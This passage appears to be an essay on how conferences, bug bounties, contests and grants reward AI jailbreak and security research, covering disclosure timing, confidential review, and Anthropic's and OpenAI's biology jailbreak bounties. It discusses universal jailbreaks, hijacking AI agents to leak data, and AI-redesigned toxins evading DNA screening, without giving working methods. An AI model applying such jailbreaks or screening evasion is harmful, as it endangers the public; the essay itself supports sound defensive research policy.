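Inconsistent rules are a common complaint. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed ten senior and ten junior security researchers, some of whom objected that policies differ between conferences and change from year to year. When USENIX first required an ethics section in 2025, it rejected over 20% of the submissions in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. The rejections are strong evidence that a conference can enforce a rule this way, but much weaker evidence about whether authors thought harder about harm, because a paper could fail just by lacking the right heading.

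Several interviewees warned that too much regulation could produce mere compliance, such as authors asking a language model to write the ethics section. Hantke and colleagues also searched papers from the four leading security conferences and found words related to ethics in 22.3% of those from 2024, the last year before USENIX's requirement. USENIX has dropped the requirement after two years, which leaves little time to learn whether it changed what researchers release.

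### The protein-screening paper in *Science*

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) earned full academic credit even though the team had early results two years before publication. The study tested whether freely available AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins to evade the software that companies making DNA to order use to screen for potentially harmful genetic sequences. The software could not reliably detect the redesigned versions. The team then developed and deployed patches, which greatly improved detection of the versions more likely to work like the originals.

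According to The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the work began as preparation for a workshop in October 2023. Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and the biochemist David Baker used AI to produce variants of a toxin's genetic code. Virtually all of the potentially harmful variants passed screening at four companies. Greg McKelvey Jr., then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, brought the paper to the workshop and told the researchers they probably didn't want to distribute it.

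*Science* published the study on October 2, 2025, with twelve named authors, and it is cited like any other article. The same twelve people also wrote a companion report on the process and their recommendations, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. Further research and peer review probably took up part of the two years between the workshop and the article, so restraint doesn't explain the whole delay.

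Waiting may have improved the paper. By 2025, the team could report a repair as well as the screening failure it could have reported in 2023, so the paper contributed to defense as well as attack. The people who fixed the weakness shared the credit for finding it, so they had a reason to cooperate with the plan to publish.

The team was unusually well placed to wait, however. Horvitz is Microsoft's chief scientific officer and did not need the paper for a job application. The team also had a government official to warn it about the danger, which few students have. Nobody else published the same result first, but a student working on a popular kind of jailbreak could not count on that for two years.

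### Why a jailbreak is harder to hold back

Wittmann and colleagues call DNA synthesis a choke point because a design on a computer is harmless until somebody makes it. Anyone could run the open-source design tools, and nobody could recall them, but the DNA companies could still stop an attack by patching their screening software. A developer that hosts its own chatbot controls a similar point, but nobody controls one for an open-weight model.

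Withholding a jailbreak is also worth only as much as an attacker would have to spend to find another one. FAR.AI found a jailbreak prompt for Grok 4.5 for about $58, so paying staff to vet requests for a prompt like that would be a waste. The same search failed on Claude Fable 5, so a working prompt for that model would be much more valuable to an attacker, and restricting access to it would make sense.

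Jailbreaks are also harder to contain because they can be short. A person can memorize a few lines or retype them from a screenshot, whereas someone who wants the thousands of redesigned sequences in the protein study has to obtain a large file or have the skill to make new ones. Each new person who sees a jailbreak is therefore more likely to leak it, and a single leak makes all the earlier vetting useless.

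The practice most worth copying from the protein case is fixing the weakness before publication, which works for any weakness that a developer can fix. Long-term secrecy is harder to justify for jailbreaks, except for the few that would be difficult to rediscover and would help someone do serious harm.

### Confidential review and badges

USENIX's 2027 rules let reviewers see material that the public does not. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more formal version, in which authors would list every safety claim in a paper about an advanced model and assign each claim to one of three tiers.

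| Tier | What the authors do | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Release everything someone needs to rerun the test | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | Show the artifacts to a confidential panel or approved auditors, and publish a summary and the reasons for secrecy | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | Explain why even confidential review is impossible | Background information only |

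Vishwarupe and colleagues' proposal is mainly for claims that a model is safe enough to release. It would also cover any paper that tests an advanced model's ability to carry out cyberattacks on its own, whatever the paper concludes, and that includes many capability demonstrations. A paper that reports only a jailbreak's success rate would probably fall outside the proposal, though the same arrangement could work for it.

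A confidential panel could have settled some earlier disputes. Its members could have read the Illinois agent's records to see whether GPT-4 had copied published exploits, and run the Italian team's 20 poems. Readers would still have to take the panel's word for the result, which is worse than being able to repeat the test but much better than having only the authors' word.

Each accepted paper would carry the label "Publicly Reproducible", "Confidentially Reviewed" or "Restricted Claim". The idea comes from the Association for Computing Machinery's badges, which distinguish artifacts that are available, reviewed or validated. Under that scheme, authors can show reviewers proprietary material without publishing it.

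The proposed labels would give cautious authors some recognition, but less than authors who release everything, because a claim in the controlled tier counts for less than one in the public tier. If the panel thinks the material is safe to publish and the authors disagree, the published verdict on the paper would weaken their claim. This ranking can be wrong for attack papers, since a jailbreak that a panel has reproduced is better established than one whose prompts are public but that nobody else has tried. A badge for confirmed results would reward the checking, whether or not the prompts were public. It would not let other researchers run the code, and being able to run it may be part of why runnable benchmarks attract more citations.

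Confidential review can also favor insiders. The panel that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose would have five to seven members, each either an academic without ties to AI companies or a staff member of a government AI safety institute. Members would serve three-year terms and step aside from papers by anyone they had worked with in the past five years. These limits are meant to keep companies from controlling the panel and should help, but they would also exclude independent researchers. Those researchers might also have trouble qualifying as approved auditors, in which case they could neither check the restricted work nor build on it.

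Outsiders already face smaller obstacles at these conferences. NeurIPS requires authors to have a profile on the reviewing site OpenReview, and a new profile without an institutional email address can take up to two weeks to be approved. USENIX requires at least one author per accepted paper to register at the full price instead of the student rate, though authors can ask for help if they can't afford it. A panel that dealt mostly with people it already knew would add to these barriers.

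Vishwarupe and colleagues propose logging who opens the confidential files, which would help investigators trace a leaked dataset. The logs would be less useful for a short jailbreak, since a reviewer could remember it without copying anything. It may be safer for one trusted person to run such a prompt and report the result. But the proposal allows a single reviewer only for material unrelated to dangerous capabilities, so more people would see the most sensitive prompts than any other material.

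The first trial would handle at most five papers per round. That could be enough at first, since only four of the 54 teams in Happe and Cito's sample withheld or restricted their code for security reasons. If the label became valuable, far more authors would want it, and the panel would have to grow or turn some away. Well-connected authors would probably do better in that competition.

### Proving a date without publishing

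Maple and colleagues have suggested timestamped submissions. A researcher could create a simple version alone with a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters from which nobody can practically recover the file. She would add random characters to her prompts, so that nobody could work out a short prompt by hashing guesses, and then post the string. When she later released the file, anyone could repeat the calculation and confirm that she had it on the date she posted the string.

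The string would show that she had the prompts, but not that they worked. Someone could deposit a thousand untested prompts and later reveal only the one that worked. A useful deposit would therefore go to a trusted organization that ran the attack and recorded the result. Pliny could have used such a record to support the July claim of a universal jailbreak without releasing the jailbreak itself.

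Conferences already collect most of the information needed to establish who had a result first. USENIX fixes a paper's title and author list a week before the submission deadline, freezes the artifacts three days after the deadline and keeps everything confidential. If it also certified the submission date and told reviewers not to count later preprints against the paper's novelty, an author could wait for a fix before publishing without losing priority at USENIX. Rejected authors would need the certificate even more, because they would have no publication to point to.

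These rules don't bind researchers who skip conferences. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that AI companies still submit their most important technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it a legitimacy that publishing on their own websites cannot. Their argument also applies to students who need an accepted paper for an application, but not to Pliny, who gets attention without peer review.

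A conference can still influence what its authors post elsewhere. It could reject papers whose authors had published working prompts before telling a developer who could have fixed the weakness. USENIX came close to this in its 2026 guidelines by expecting authors to report to the developer immediately. Such a rule would let authors post an early preprint with the result and hold back only the prompts.

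### Rewarding new weaknesses, checks and care

Javier Rando argues in ICLR Blogposts for a higher novelty bar for attack papers. This would change which papers get in, but not what their authors release. More credit would go to people who find new kinds of weakness, which are often the hardest to fix quickly and the most useful to attackers. A conference that raised the bar would therefore have an even greater need for a firm rule on telling developers about weaknesses.

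NeurIPS could support such a bar through its contribution types. Authors choose a type, such as theory or negative results, and reviewers receive guidance on how to judge papers of that type. NeurIPS could add a type for attacks and include Rando's tests in the guidance. Experienced researchers could more easily predict what reviewers consider new, so the guidance would need public examples to be fair to students without well-connected advisers.

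Credit for checking attacks has recently become harder to get at one leading conference. USENIX invited replication papers, which confirm, refute or refine earlier results, for 2026 but has dropped them for 2027. The timing is unfortunate because the exemption for adversarial risk will leave more results that readers cannot check. Vishwarupe and colleagues point to a 2025 proposal by Schaeffer and colleagues for machine learning conferences to create a track for refutations and critiques. Chris Rohlf's analysis of the Illinois study could have earned a conference publication in such a track instead of only a blog post. But a new track would help little with withheld attacks unless critics could also see the prompts.

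Conferences could also make restraint easier to see. Hantke and colleagues asked their interviewees about a badge for "profound ethical considerations" and a published review of each paper's ethics. The badge could easily reward authors for writing well about ethics, regardless of what they did. A published review could stick to facts, such as when the authors told the developer, how long they waited and what they withheld. IEEE S&P already prints a summary of up to 500 words with each accepted paper, in which reviewers explain why they accepted it and what concerns remain. Adding the disclosure dates would take a sentence or two, and a student who had delayed a paper to protect users could show that record to an employer.

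## Bounties, prizes and grants as other sources of reward

AI companies, contest organizers and funders can pay a careful researcher, while conferences can only publish her paper. Payment may matter more to a student without a salary. But the money comes with conditions, and two of the highest-paying jailbreak programs require participants to sign a confidentiality agreement.

### Two bounties for jailbreaks

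A bug bounty is a payment to an outsider who privately reports a flaw. Bounties are well established in software security. Google alone paid $17 million in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. AI developers now pay for some jailbreaks too.

Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak under its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), with "universal jailbreak" here meaning one technique that works across a wide range of requests. It gives accepted applicants a set of harmful questions about biology and free access to a model with the same safeguards as its most advanced one. It pays more if the jailbreak gets more detailed and accurate answers from the model, and it alone decides the amount.

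OpenAI (2026) runs a similar program and doubled its top payment to $50,000 in July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* describes the April round, in which a single prompt had to get answers to five biology questions in a new chat without setting off the company's moderation system. Only the first person to do this could receive the full $25,000.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Top payment | $35,000 | $50,000 |
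| What counts | A new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to Anthropic's biology questions | A universal jailbreak that defeats OpenAI's biology test |
| Partial success | Lower payments on a sliding scale | Smaller awards if OpenAI chooses |
| Who may take part | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts |
| What participants may publish | That the program exists and that they belong to it, and more only if Anthropic agrees | Participants sign a confidentiality agreement, which in April covered all prompts, responses, findings and communications |

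These programs set a higher bar than a jailbreak leaderboard, since a slightly better variant of a known attack would probably earn nothing. Participants have to break safeguards that a company claims are strong, using requests that the company forbids, which is close to what Javier Rando wants from a jailbreak paper. However, a company can pay for a jailbreak without knowing why it works, so the bounty gives participants no direct reason to find out.

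Both bounties cover only biology. Anthropic also takes reports of jailbreaks that make Claude Fable 5 help with cyberattacks, but does not mention payment in its announcement of that program. A researcher who finds that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice would not qualify for either bounty, even if the advice could hurt many people.

The payments have risen. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in one earlier round and $25,000 in another. The increases may mean that jailbreaks have become harder to find, that the companies consider them more dangerous, or both. Companies will pay more for one good jailbreak than many students earn in a year, though few people are likely to collect the money.

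### Money instead of a publication

Participants in Anthropic's program must sign a confidentiality agreement. They may not disclose any jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even one the company has already fixed. They also may not reveal the test questions, details of the safeguards or the names of other participants. Anthropic may keep, share and publish the data they submit, with no further obligation to them. So Anthropic could publish a finding in a paper while the person who made it still needed permission to write about it.

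Participants may say that they were selected for the program, which has some value on a résumé because Anthropic vets applicants. But the terms do not list success among the things they may disclose, so unless Anthropic agrees otherwise, a participant who found a universal jailbreak can tell an employer no more than one who found nothing. Participants with better results have more reason to want a publication and give up more by signing.

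An established professional may not mind this. She gets paid, her colleagues may already know how good she is, and she can publish other work. A student applying to doctoral programs could use $35,000 to pay for a year of study, but her application would still lack the paper. She might reasonably prefer to publish even if she thought private reporting was safer.

Suppose the student also needs $6,000 to live on while she searches full-time for three months. To cover her costs on average, she needs at least a 17% chance of earning Anthropic's top payment or a 12% chance of earning OpenAI's. Even with the 17% chance, she would get nothing about five times out of six, a risk that someone with a salary can accept much more easily.

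The chance of success probably depends heavily on skill. UK AISI quickly found jailbreaks for cyberattacks in GPT-5.6 Sol, while FAR.AI tried known techniques on the same model and found no jailbreak that met its standard. If biology jailbreaks are similar, these bounties pay very well for a few specialists but are a poor bet for everyone else.

Anthropic's free model access removes one cost for an unfunded student, but only if she is accepted into the bounty program. OpenAI asks applicants for their affiliation and experience, and she may have neither. She could gain experience by publishing jailbreaks of public models, but private bounties are meant to replace that behavior. A company could avoid encouraging it by accepting newcomers who pass a harmless test, such as getting past a filter that blocks requests for cake recipes.

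OpenAI's April rule of paying the first finder in full also created a race for priority within the program. If two participants were equally close to a working jailbreak, the one who submitted a day later might get only a smaller award. Rewarding speed does less harm here than with preprints because the company receives the jailbreak privately. But a participant still has reason to submit a barely working prompt before understanding it.

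### Better terms for ordinary software flaws

By contrast, OpenAI lets anyone look for ordinary security flaws, and now pays at least as well for them. In November, it raised the base payment for a critical flaw in a core product to as much as $30,000, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). Exceptional findings can still earn a base payment of up to $100,000, which bonuses can raise to about $172,000. In an example from Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*, a flaw that let an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click would now earn $51,577, up from $6,500.

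The finder of that flaw would therefore earn slightly more than OpenAI's top payment for a biology jailbreak, and could also get public credit. In an earlier version of the security program's rules, OpenAI asked finders to keep the details confidential until it authorized their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days of receiving the report. It also promised to credit the first person to report a flaw that led it to change its code or settings. These terms are close to normal coordinated disclosure, although a 90-day aim is weaker than a right to publish after 90 days.

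OpenAI left jailbreaks out of that program because they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Nicholas Carlini makes a similar distinction in his rule that patchable weaknesses justify delaying publication. After OpenAI blocks a jailbreak, a reworded version may still work, or the original may work on another company's model.

That is a good reason to keep the prompts secret longer, but a much weaker reason to keep everything secret. A participant could say publicly that she had found a universal jailbreak, when she reported it, and how long the company took to block it, without publishing the prompt. This would give employers something to check and the public some idea of how well the safeguards were working.

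OpenAI (2026) launched a public program in March that falls between these two kinds and covers other AI risks. It pays, for example, for a way to hijack someone else's AI agent and make it leak private information, if the method works at least half the time. It does not pay for jailbreaks. The top payment is $7,500, and SecurityWeek reports that earning it requires a serious, reproducible problem and clear recommended fixes.

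This is probably the easiest of OpenAI's AI safety bounties for the student to try, because she can work on the public product and does not need a chemistry or biology background. Asking for a recommended fix also encourages a little defensive thinking, although writing a recommendation takes far less work than building and testing a defense. If the security program's confidentiality rules apply, a student who wants both money and a paper would do better to study hijacked agents than jailbreaks. SecurityWeek reports that the safety program follows those rules, with several additions.

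In the earlier version of the rules, OpenAI also said that it might, in very limited cases, reward academic research on model safety, and it invited people to send in their papers. A researcher rewarded for a finished paper could both publish and be paid. But the money would come too late to cover the student's rent while she does the research, and she could not count on getting it.

### What other companies accept

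Anthropic and OpenAI are unusual in paying for jailbreaks. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, from developers of large models to sellers of AI applications. They drew the vendors from product lists by Gartner, a market research company, and searched bounty platforms and company websites for a way to report flaws.

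Piao and colleagues found a channel for outside reports at 64% of the vendors and none at the other 36% (96 companies). The 64% figure is slightly generous because it includes vendors that offered only an email address with a few lines of text. Only 18% of all the vendors (48 companies) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies.

The policies that did mention them often excluded the problems that jailbreak researchers study. Piao and colleagues found that policies that addressed a problem accepted reports about it at very different rates.

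| Type of problem | Share in scope |
|---|---|
| Breaches of ordinary security goals | 91% |
| Copying a model | 90% |
| Inputs that fool a model into a wrong answer | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| Hallucination | 17% |

Since only 48 vendors mentioned AI vulnerabilities, the 27% amounts to at most about 13 companies, or 5% of the full sample. A student who finds a jailbreak in any given AI product is unlikely to find that the vendor has a policy inviting such reports, let alone that it pays for them, so posting the jailbreak may be the only way to be rewarded for it.

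Piao and colleagues classed 115 vendors as "silent" because they take security reports but their policies don't mention AI. Some of these vendors might still accept a jailbreak report. Companies can also be less responsive than their policies suggest. Piao and colleagues cite Boucher and colleagues, who reported a weakness in several commercial language systems and got little response. Most of the providers had not fixed it at the time.

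The policies may also direct attention away from common problems. Piao and colleagues linked 320 recorded AI incidents to vendors in their sample and found that most public incidents concerned content safety, while vendors and academic researchers tended to deal with technical vulnerabilities. The comparison is limited because journalists and users can easily spot a chatbot that gives terrible advice but rarely notice someone copying a model. Still, a researcher who chooses work based on the bounties offered will spend little time on harmful content outside biology.

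Piao and colleagues report that critics have called for standardized reports, legal protection for researchers and a way to pass reports between companies. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed standard flaw reports and legal protection in 2025. One jailbreak often works on several models, so with a standard report the student could describe it once and send the same document to each developer, instead of learning a new form and a new definition of a flaw every time. If the developers acknowledged each report with a date, she would also have some evidence that she found the jailbreak first.

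Legal protection is usually a safe harbor, a company's promise not to take legal action against people who test its systems in good faith. Large institutions have lawyers who can judge the risk of testing without a safe harbor, but the student doesn't, and a threatening letter could end her project even if the company would lose in court.

Existing safe harbors have conditions. OpenAI's earlier rules protected research on model safety as well as software flaws, but required people to report unconditionally and without making threats. It is unclear whether a researcher who set a 90-day publication deadline, as Carlini did with ChatGPT, would have met those conditions. A standard agreement could settle this by stating that a reasonable publication deadline is not a threat.

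A standard form and a safe harbor would make private reporting easier and safer, but neither includes payment, and a student who needs a publication would still need one after sending the report.

### Payment and junk reports

Paying for reports can attract people who care only about the payment. According to Clubic, the open-source project curl ended its bounty program in January 2026 after a surge in unreliable reports, some written with AI. A project's maintainers have to read each report before they know whether it is worthless.

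Bounties can make junk reports profitable when reports are cheap to produce. Suppose someone uses an AI system to write 1,000 reports at 10 cents each, and one describes a real flaw that earns a $500 bounty. The sender spends $100 and makes a $400 profit. If the project's volunteers need 20 minutes to check each report, they spend about 333 hours. A larger bounty makes the problem worse because the sender can profit even if a smaller share of the reports is useful.

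Companies can make junk reports less profitable by asking for proof. Anthropic says in the policy for its separate security bounty that it will not pay for a report that lacks enough detail to reproduce the problem. OpenAI's new rules offer a 15% bonus for a reliable demonstration. Clubic notes that OpenAI does not present the bonus as a response to junk reports, and Help Net Security explains that a good demonstration helps engineers isolate the flaw and develop a fix.

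Both measures reward good work without excluding newcomers. OpenAI's new loyalty program helps newcomers less because it pays larger bonuses at higher tiers, so a student's first report earns less than an identical one from a regular participant. The program may keep skilled people reporting privately, which is good for OpenAI's users, but it also widens the gap between established researchers and beginners.

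Junk submissions are easier to filter out of jailbreak bounties than software bounties. When a bounty uses five fixed questions, the company can test each submitted prompt automatically and discard it if the model refuses. An expert needs to read the answers only if the prompt gets past the safeguards. Strict vetting of applicants is therefore harder to justify as a way to keep out junk, although a company may still want to know who is trying to extract information about biological weapons.

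AI systems could also change who collects bounties. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's engineers already use its models to find and reproduce flaws, and that the company is bringing in researchers from the security firm Cathedral to test its defenses with those models. As companies find more of the easy flaws themselves, outsiders will have to find harder ones to get paid. This should raise the quality of paid work, but beginners will have fewer chances to earn a first bounty.

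### A contest with prizes for both sides

Bounties pay people to find ways to make a system fail. A contest can also pay people to build a system that withstands such attempts, and the contest's rules determine how attractive that work is.

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) planned a contest between defenders and attackers. Defenders would have to build a program that could tell pictures of birds from pictures of bicycles. The program could decline to answer, but it could never give a confident wrong answer. Attackers would win a small prize for finding a picture that was obviously a bird or a bicycle to every human judge but that the program confidently got wrong.

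The organizers planned to give half the prize money to defenders and half to attackers. They would select promising defenses every few weeks and offer a prize for breaking each one. The first defense to survive 90 days after selection would win the entire defender half, though the organizers might add smaller prizes for defenses that survived for less time.

An equal split of the money does not make attack and defense equally attractive. If an attacker has a chance q of breaking a defense in any given week, its chance of lasting about 13 weeks is

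chance of survival = (1 − q)¹³.

The organizers had not settled the size of the prize pool. With an invented pool of $100,000, the defender prize would be $50,000.

| Chance of a break each week | Chance of surviving 90 days | Average winnings for the defender |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | $25,700 |
| 10% | 25% | $12,700 |
| 20% | 5.5% | $2,700 |

These averages assume that no other defense wins first. A team that builds a fairly good defense, with a 10% chance of failing each week, loses three times out of four. Attackers face much less risk, since they might earn $2,000 for breaking a defense in their first week and then move on to the next one. The contest would suit a laboratory with enough funding to wait, while a student might sensibly choose to attack.

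As in academic publishing, one mistake was enough to defeat a defense. This makes sense if the goal is a system that never fails. But a defense that makes attacks ten times as difficult is also valuable, and under these rules its builders might get nothing. Partial prizes for lasting 30 or 60 days would reward some of that progress.

A program that always declined to answer would never be wrong, so Brown and colleagues required each defense to answer correctly on at least 80% of ordinary test pictures. A contest for chatbot filters would need a similar rule, because a filter that blocks every chemistry question also blocks students' homework questions.

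The contest also required defenders to publish their code, and the organizers planned to publish each week's attacks. New defenses had to withstand every picture that attackers had already submitted. But the organizers asked attackers only for the pictures, so a team with a powerful secret method could use it to win repeatedly. If the organizers had required a short explanation before paying, attackers would have shared more of what they had learned.

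Publishing the winning entries weekly was safe because a strange picture of a bicycle is harmless. A contest for biology jailbreaks could not do the same, but it could publish the winners' names and the number of defenses they broke. This would give winners a public record, which the private bounties do not provide.

The same principle applies when a contest gives points for both finding and repairing flaws. If one team finds ten flaws and repairs two, while another finds six and repairs all six, the winner depends on how many points each find and each repair earns.

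| | Three points per flaw found, one per repair | One point per flaw found, three per repair |
|---|---|---|
| Ten found, two repaired | 32 | 16 |
| Six found, six repaired | 24 | 24 |

Teams that know the scoring weights in advance will divide their time accordingly, so organizers who want more defensive work can give it more weight at no cost. But they have to test the repairs, or teams will collect points by switching off the faulty part of a program.

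An unfunded student could have entered the 2018 contest as an attacker fairly easily. The possible attacks Brown and colleagues listed included trying different pictures until one fools the program, which needs no expensive hardware. Their rules let a team submit up to ten attacks a day if one member had an email address linked to a paper on the preprint server arXiv, and someone without such a paper could write to the review board. The arXiv requirement is a small obstacle compared with a confidentiality agreement, but it again makes entry easier for people who have already published.

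Building a defense would have been harder for her. She would have needed enough computing power to train an image classifier, and when the organizers chose which defenses to put prizes on, they preferred ones that a peer-reviewed venue had already accepted. Organizers who want students to build defenses would need to lend them computing power and judge their entries without considering earlier publications.

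### Grants and the cost of defensive work

A grant pays a researcher before she has a result, so she has an income even if the project fails. This makes grants better than bounties or prizes for slow projects, including most defensive work.

Calls for public grants for AI security research predate ChatGPT. In July 2022, researchers at Georgetown and Stanford brought together people from industry, universities, law and government to discuss attacks on AI systems. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) reports that most participants wanted public research programs to emphasize AI security more, including by funding open-source tools that help people build safer systems. Most also wanted governments to go beyond writing standards and provide test beds (places to try out attacks and defenses) or make security audits possible.

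The individual authors did not necessarily endorse all of these recommendations, but the reasoning has held up well. Musser and colleagues pointed out that repairing an AI model may require expensive retraining, may make it worse at ordinary tasks, or may be impossible. A company might therefore keep a system online despite a known weakness. If repairs are this difficult, finding a weakness does little for users by itself, and someone has to fund the longer work of protecting them.

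Open-source tools are a good use of grants because building them rarely leads to a conference paper or a bounty. Zhang's call for more credit for defense also applies to this work, but a grant can support it without waiting for conference reviewers to value it more.

If a student can live on $2,000 a month and needs nine months to build and test a defense, the project costs $18,000. The $50,000 that OpenAI offers for one universal jailbreak would pay for nearly three such projects. The comparison is not entirely fair to OpenAI, because it pays the bounty only for a jailbreak that works, while a funder of defenses would inevitably pay for some projects that produce nothing useful.

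A public test bed would also let the student attack and defend a realistic system with permission, and other researchers could repeat her work on the same system. With only a public chat window, she cannot put her own filter in front of a commercial model and measure its effect, and she risks losing her account if she keeps sending forbidden requests.

A funder that ranks grant applicants by their past publications will choose people who already have credit, so a student may publish a quick jailbreak paper to become eligible. Funders could avoid this by offering beginners small grants to repeat a published result. The student would learn the methods, the funder would see whether she works carefully, and readers would find out whether the original result was right. At $4,000 for two months of work, a funder could try 12 beginners for less than one $50,000 bounty.

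Grant conditions can also influence publication. A funder might want to read a paper before its release, which could protect the public if the paper contained dangerous details. Unlike the team behind the protein study in *Science*, a student working alone has no government official to warn her, but a funder with the right experts could do so.

The same review would be harmful if it could continue indefinitely. A useful grant condition would name the kinds of detail that the funder may ask the researcher to remove, set a deadline for the funder's decision, and let her publish the general result regardless. It should also guarantee her remaining payments if she agrees to withhold something, so that she doesn't lose money for protecting the public at the funder's request.

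A funder usually has less control over a finished paper than a company has over a bounty report, because the funder has already paid for most of the work. But a student who is still owed the last payment or hopes for another grant might soften an embarrassing finding without being asked. Funding from several sources would reduce this pressure, though an unfunded student can rarely choose among funders.

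### The power to bury a finding

The terms of the jailbreak bounties give both companies considerable power to suppress the reports they buy. A participant in Anthropic's program who thinks a jailbreak remains dangerous, or that the public should know about a fixed one, needs Anthropic's permission to say so. The April agreement with OpenAI covered communications as well as prompts and findings, so a participant could not freely publish OpenAI's reply if the company dismissed her report or took months to act.

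Both companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, since the answers could help someone make a biological weapon and published test questions would be useless for later rounds. These terms do not show that either company has suppressed anything. But outsiders cannot tell whether a company fixes every reported jailbreak or pays for the reports and does nothing, because the people who know have signed agreements not to discuss it.

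The temptation to keep findings quiet probably grew in June 2026, when the government's response to one report took Fable 5 offline for 19 days. $35,000 is trivial compared with losing a major product for that long. Anthropic has since promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks, which limits what a confidentiality agreement can hide from officials. The promise doesn't help customers or other researchers, who may never hear of the finding.

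Companies could reduce the suspicion without publishing any prompts by reporting every six months how many universal jailbreaks they had paid for, how serious each one was and how long it took to fix. They could all rate cyber jailbreaks on the severity scale that Anthropic and its partners drafted, but biology would need its own version. An outside auditor would have to check the figures, since a company that wanted to hide a bad result could leave it out of the count.

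Companies could also let participants publish a basic account after a fixed period, such as 90 days after the report, naming the finder, the model and the date of any fix. A company that wanted a longer delay would have to persuade an independent reviewer that even these facts were dangerous. This would give a student something to show an employer and make the private program more attractive to people who now prefer to publish.

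Secrecy is least effective for jailbreaks that are easy to find, because anyone who turns down the bounty can find and post the same one. A company has the best chance of keeping a finding secret when only a few specialists could make it, and those specialists are also the most likely to qualify for its private program.
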